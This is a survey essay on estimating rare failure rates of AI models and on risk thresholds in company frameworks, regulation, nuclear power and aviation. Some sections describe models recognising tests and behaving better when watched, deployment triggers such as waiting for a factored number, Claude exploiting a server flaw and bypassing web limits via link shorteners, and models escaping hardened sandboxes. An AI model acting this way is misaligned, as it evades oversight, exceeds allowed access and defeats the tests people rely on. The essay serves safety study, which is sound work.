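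Angell and colleagues make the copy by shifting the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, towards unsafe behaviour. They report that their estimates match those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of about 10⁻⁴.

The method works poorly for kinds of failure that the copy rarely produces. Suppose the file agent also destroys the database by overwriting it on one request in 10,000, but the copy does so on only one in a million. The 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain no overwriting, so the estimate stays at about 10⁻⁵ when the true rate is 11 times higher. If one case appears, its weight is 100 and the estimate jumps to about 10%.

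Reichherzer and colleagues found errors of this kind in tests on the Qwen3-8B model. Where the copy's failures seldom matched the original's, estimates from reweighting ranged from about 1% of the directly measured rate to 11 times it. They prefer to extrapolate from versions of the model that fail more often. Safety training changes the probability of each next token, and they reverse this change in steps until failures are common. They count failures at one such point, use the token probabilities to calculate how fast the rate is changing there, and extend a line with that slope back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, for rates down to a few in 100,000. One of the other four was about an eighth of the measured rate, a dangerous error because it makes the model seem safer than it is.

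The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps changing at about the same pace all the way back. An auditor also can't tell in advance whether reweighting will work, because checking whether the two sets of failures match requires the large direct sample that the method is meant to replace. The evidence so far covers one base model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

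Yang and colleagues estimated much lower rates by adjusting the weights of a copy of the model until the event became common. Most of their events were simple, such as a particular token appearing in a text of up to 50 tokens, so they could calculate accurate reference rates. On the small model GPT-2, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 95% of repeated estimates were typically accurate to within a factor of 15, using 128 samples each once the copy had been trained. Direct sampling would need about 10¹¹ outputs to measure a rate of 10⁻⁹ to within 10%. But a token is far easier to specify than "deletes important data", and the usual diagnostics can fail to reveal that the copy misses a whole way of failing. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of a copy. They repeatedly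 shift computation to the unfinished outputs that seem more likely to lead to the event, judging by the model's internal representations.

### Estimates without an example of failure

Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), study models that always choose the most likely token, so only the input is random. To use importance sampling, the engineer has to find inputs that cause the failure, which is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training. They instead record the model's activations on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to them, and calculate how much of that distribution falls in the region where the model would fail. The estimated probability can be above zero even if nobody has seen a failure.

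Parulekar and Liu (2026) compare such methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and events whose true rates, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, were already known from about four billion random inputs. For the rarest events, searching for inputs that produce the event often found none, which gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's method avoided zero estimates but overestimated the rates, most of all for the rarest events. It treats different components of the activations as independent, though they may not be.

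Parulekar and Liu's method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If an activation has to pass nine thresholds in turn, and has a one-in-ten chance of passing each one after passing those before it, the overall probability is 10⁻⁹. Its estimates were less biased than Wu and Hilton's but more scattered, and some were far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong tails. Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An engineer who has to enforce a risk limit might reasonably prefer the one that overestimates.

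These methods can estimate rates far below what the rule of three allows because engineers have access to the model's internals. A computer can calculate exactly how likely the file agent is to produce a given command, so the methods may show how often the agent will choose direct deletion. They cannot show how often archiving will destroy the database, because nobody can do the same calculation for the archive disk filling up.

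### From test requests to real ones

An accurate estimate of how often a model responds harmfully to one request may not predict how often it does so for another, even one with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the tested models. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 19% with the paraphrase that raised it most.

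Jones and colleagues use this variation to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. They estimate the probability of failure for each test request and look at the highest values. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. For large n, they assume that

−log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose that one request in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its previous value. If the same ratio holds, the exponent will be about 2.7 for one request in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 requests should fail about 1.7% of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

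They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest ones. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer, because they could calculate it without sampling.

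The forecast assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, and that the trend continues beyond the data. A factor of ten is also a wide margin of error for a risk limit, since a forecast of 0.5% would satisfy a limit of 1% while the true figure could be 5%. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model, which would break the first assumption.

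### Models that recognise tests

The model itself can also break the link between tests and use. Hubinger starts with the case in which it can't. Suppose a model passes n tests, then handles m tasks in deployment, and all of them come from the same distribution. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in deployment is

m / (m + n + 1).

With 10,000 clean tests and a million tasks, this is 99%. To lower it to 1%, the developers would need about 99 tests for every task. But the formula gives some protection even against a model that misbehaves deliberately. If such a model can't tell tests from tasks, it can only misbehave at random and risk doing so during a test. Hubinger calculates that if it misbehaves at the rate that gives it the best chance of passing every test and then misbehaving in deployment, and it does pass every test, it misbehaves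 in deployment with probability m/(m + n), almost the same as before.

This protection disappears if the model can recognise deployment. It might look at the date, or wait for an input that is easy to check but hard to produce. Hubinger uses Christiano's example of the factors of a very large number that was published as a mathematical challenge. Testers who can't factor the number can't write the input that would reveal the behaviour. Hubinger adds that the model could even wait for a proof of an open conjecture, which nobody knows to exist, so testers couldn't even show that the dangerous input is possible.

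Even imperfect recognition makes tests much less informative. Suppose the file agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does 99.9% of the time, and otherwise destroys the database on 1% of tasks. Only about ten of 10,000 tests go unrecognised, so there is a 90% chance that the agent passes them all. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.03% on theFAILURE rate, about a thirtieth of the true rate in deployment. Each additional test of the same kind adds little information, and the engineer doesn't know which tests the agent failed to recognise.

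There is evidence that real models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore be absent in real use. Better estimates of rare failures don't solve this problem if they are based on prompts that look like tests, because the failure rate may be different in real use.

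In a control evaluation, evaluators assume that a model intends to cause harm and measure how often the safeguards around it fail over a set of tasks. A developer can use the result in a safety case without showing that the model's intentions are good, but the tasks must still be representative of those in deployment.

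## Risk thresholds in company frameworks and regulation

Even with an accurate failure rate, a company can't decide whether to release a model until someone sets a threshold. Developers of advanced AI use two kinds. A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon. A risk threshold concerns how likely harm is and how bad it would be. For example, it might rule out a release that raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 0.1 percentage points.

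### What a model could do and what it probably will do

For the file agent, the ability to delete the database could serve as a capability threshold, while a 1% chance of loss per task is a risk threshold. An agent that cannot delete files stays below the capability threshold whatever it tries. An agent with permission to delete is above that threshold, but may still stay within the risk threshold if it rarely uses the permission.

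A capability threshold works much like a possibilistic definition for models that fall below it. If a model can't help build a weapon however anyone prompts it, nobody has to estimate how many people will ask. A strict possibilistic rule would ban a model above the threshold, but companies usually add safeguards and release it, so they need to know how often the safeguards fail.

Some capability thresholds also depend on probabilities. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to poorly or moderately resourced groups results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply this threshold, an assessor needs a rough estimate of how many such groups exist and how often they would succeed. But a model reaches a lower threshold, for stealth and situational awareness, when Google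 "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards, so the possibility alone is enough.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued for explicit risk thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they directly limit what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advised companies to choose a risk threshold, use it to set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those. They thought that regulators should eventually set the limits, and that risk thresholds should guide decisions more directly if risk estimates improved.

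For example, suppose that ten groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. A model that doubles this chance adds about one percentage point to the yearly risk. If the limit on added risk is 0.1 points, the model may raise each group's chance by at most 0.01 points, and the company would set its capability threshold at the level of skill that produces this rise. If there are actually 100 groups, the permitted rise is ten times smaller. An error in the estimated number of groups therefore carries over into the capability threshold, and nobody could detect it from the threshold alone.

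*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 experienced forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a leading team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, but only to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on the models and on orders for synthetic DNA.

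These estimates are expert opinions about something with hardly any track record, but they can still be useful. If the limit is 0.1 percentage points, the 1.2-point increase without safeguards would exceed it even if the experts overestimated the increase tenfold. The increase with safeguards is 0.1 points, exactly at the limit, so even a small error could change whether it is acceptable.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks and divided each attack into steps. Experts and simulated experts then estimated how a given score on hacking benchmarks would change the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage. Estimating these separately makes it easier to see which guess matters most, though the link from benchmark scores to real attacks is still a matter of judgement.

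### Arguing from inability and arguing from risk

A safety case can rest on either kind of threshold. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call the argument from capability an inability argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. These are all the ways in which the model could cause a catastrophe.
2. Each of them requires one of these capabilities.
3. The model lacks all of these capabilities, even when skilled people try to bring them out.
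4. Therefore the model can't cause a catastrophe.

The argument is valid and contains no probabilities, but it depends on the same conditions as a classical shield. The list of pathways must be complete, and the tests may overestimate the model's abilities but must not underestimate them. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than its own assessors do, so it calls for conservative evaluations. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, in case capabilities improve fast enough to reach a critical level before the next assessment.

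Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Rather than rely only on that judgement, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage.

In an argument from risk, a company accepts that the model may have the capability and multiplies the probability that somebody, or the model itself, attempts the harm by the probability that the safeguards fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this structure but states its main claims in words rather than numbers. One is that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe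 if a model has such misalignment.

Readers can put very different numbers on these words. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would not contain it is 0.4%. With 5% and 50%, it is 2.5%, about six times as high. The report also claims that the threat modelling is sufficient. This claim concerns which pathways exist, so the argument from risk also relies on a complete list of pathways.

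OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Those industries are more complicated precedents than their well-known risk figures imply.

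### Nuclear power: from the credible to the probable

In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission judged proposed reactors by their "maximum credible accident", typically a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. Under its 1962 siting rules, a person at the edge of the site could receive a whole-body dose of at most 25 rem in the two hours after the assumed release. Nobody had to estimate the accident's probability, but regulators still had to decide which accidents were credible, and they left out a rupture of the reactor vessel because they thought it too unlikely.

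The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen led, estimated probabilities instead. His team drew event trees, which start with a fault and branch each time a safeguard works or fails. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency pump fails on one demand in 100, and so does the backup pump. If the failures are independent, the core loses cooling with a frequency of

10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per year.

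If a tenth of the faults that stop the main pump also stop the backup, the figure is about eleven times higher.

The study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. It also found that small leaks, equipment faults and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that engineers had designed the safety systems to handle. A review panel later found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, causing a small leak that human error made worse, and a core partly melted.

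In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals. For people who live near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Regulators also use a benchmark of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage, which people can compare with the accident record. By the end of 2011, five large power reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had melted down in roughly 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison is crude because the designs differed and the benchmark is American, but it would be impossible with a standard that only required risk to be "acceptable".

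### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

Aviation regulators require each catastrophic failure condition of a large aircraft to have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. They started from accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators then assumed, for convenience, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which allows each a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

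Europe's rule also has a possibilistic part, which is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. This protects against mistakes in the probability estimates. An engineer who wrongly believes that a valve fails once in ten billion hours still has to make sure the aircraft survives its failure.

The standard makes an exception for software, the part of an aircraft most like an AI model. Developers don't have to show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. Instead, the industry's software standard, DO-178C, prescribes how rigorously they must write, review and test it, with the strictest requirements for programs whose errors could be catastrophic. Butler and Finelli's calculation of a million-year test suggests that developers could not have met a requirement to demonstrate that failure rate.

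Engineers could estimate the other numbers because aircraft and reactors are made of parts with known functions, and many of those parts, such as pumps and valves, fail often enough to have measurable failure rates. Designs change slowly, so old records remain relevant. Investigators study accidents and near misses. Most of the hazards also don't adapt to the defences.

AI developers have some of these advantages. They have millions of conversations, enough to measure common failures and how often a filter misses a known attack. But a neural network has no parts with separate failure rates, new models replace old ones within months, and attackers change their methods when a safeguard works. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to derive a target or check an estimate. The nuclear industry also had few meltdowns to count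 in 1975, but Rasmussen's team could base its estimate on the failure rates of parts.

### Leveson's case against relying on probabilities

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that such estimates mislead even for conventional software. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system, because accidents often happen without any component failing. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 because its software registered a brief signal from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both did what their designers had specified, so multiplying their failure rates would not have revealed the danger.

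Another objection is that analysts invent numbers for what they can't measure. Leveson and Turner describe an example in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy and offered no justification. The machine gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

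Leveson's alternative starts from hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under some worst-case surrounding conditions. Engineers ask how each control action could produce a hazard, for example by coming too early or not at all, and then design constraints that prevent it. This method is largely possibilistic. For the file agent, one hazard is a deletion that comes before anyone has checked the archive. The constraint could be a file server that blocks every deletion until a separate program has read the copy back.

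Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies these ideas to AI, and one of its seven lessons is to replace a probabilistic view of safety with a system-theoretic one. Dobbe argues that model design alone cannot make an AI system safe, and that the analysis must also cover the system's users, the people it affects, and the institutions around it. A low rate of harmful answers in a test is weak evidence that a system will be safe in a hospital where staff have stopped checking its answers.

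Defenders of risk assessment can reply that the Therac-25 figure was a bad estimate and unrepresentative of the method. The *Reactor Safety Study* used probabilities and drew attention to small leaks, which engineers who concentrated on the worst credible accident had neglected. Engineers also cannot remove every hazard, so they have to decide which to deal with first, and they will have some likelihood in mind even if they refuse to discuss it. As a compromise, the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis suggests in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004) that estimates should inform decisions alongside traditional safety principles but never be their only basis.

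The reply is convincing for reactors, where much of the data is real. It is weaker for AI catastrophes, because an estimate made without failure data is more like the Therac-25 figure than a pump's failure rate. But Leveson's method also depends on people thinking of the hazard. An analyst who never considers a full archive disk will leave it out of both a hazard list and an event tree.

### What the rules require in late 2026

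None of the three leading Western developers has a framework that limits the probability of a catastrophe to a stated number.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. For each capability threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, such as an argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The policy uses numbers to define when a model counts as dangerous, but these numbers don't set an acceptable level of danger. One threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and another is the ability to replace Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost.

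The commitment behind the thresholds has also changed. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate measures in place. The strong arguments are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. It commits to delaying development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it does not. It argues that if careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

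Google uses the word "acceptable" throughout version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026. It accepts a model below every threshold because such a model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to severe harm. Above a threshold, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. It acknowledges that this assessment is partly subjective.

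Considering other companies' models in this way replaces a limit on total risk with a limit on added risk. If ten companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, even though together they keep the risk high. Anthropic's policy also allows this reasoning, but then requires approval from the company's board and a separate trust, and the company commits to saying when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

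OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. The company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and for a model that reaches "Critical", it must also do this during development. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated its first Critical model, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The designation led to stronger safeguards, not a ban, and OpenAI says it will revise the framework.

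The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies choose their own risk limits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. For the most serious risks, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, and may add risk estimates. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached, and signatories must include a safety margin. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words. They may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable.

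California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both this law and the EU's rules.

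| Standard | Number for severity | Number for probability | Words for what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear benchmark | core damage | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | none needed |
| Aviation | catastrophic failure | about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | "extremely improbable" |
| EU code | none | none | "acceptable" |
| California's act | over 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion | none | no limit set |
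| Anthropic | none in general | none | "strong argument" |
| Google | none | none | "acceptable" |
| OpenAI | thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | none | "sufficiently minimized" |

A company can hardly violate a limit that it interprets itself. But if regulators demanded a probability today, companies might respond with figures as baseless as the one for the Therac-25. A workable compromise would be to require companies to give a range and supporting evidence with each number, so that outsiders could challenge specific estimates.

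### Removing the internet connection

Several incidents in 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to make one kind of harm as close to impossible as they could, rather than just less likely. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools with a route to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause and the stronger isolation that followed. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company moved frontier training and evaluation into offline environments in October.

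Anthropic's incidents were milder. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

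If a training run with live internet access has a one-in-10,000 chance of damaging an outside system, the expected number of incidents over 100,000 runs is ten. Better training might reduce this to one. Removing every path to the internet reduces it to zero, however often the model misbehaves. Companies can therefore cut off access for models they don't yet understand, just as an engineer can put a classical shield around a policy they can't interpret.

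It is hard to know that no path remains. Claude, for example, used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, so a restriction that seemed to remove a transition could be bypassed. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new containment, and they found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. An engineer drawing the graph from the original design would have left out those transitions.

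OpenAI therefore doesn't rely on the graph alone. It designed the controls so that one compromised component is not enough to give access to the internet, much like aviation's rule about single failures. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, monitoring automatically stops a job if a model reaches the internet, and the company can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Both measures allow for the possibility that a connection remains.

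Isolation weakens the evidence from a test, because a model that works with an imitation of the web may behave differently on the real one, or may identify the imitation as a test. Most released products also can't be isolated. An agent that looks up prices or books a journey needs web access, so companies still have to make harmful use of that access rare.
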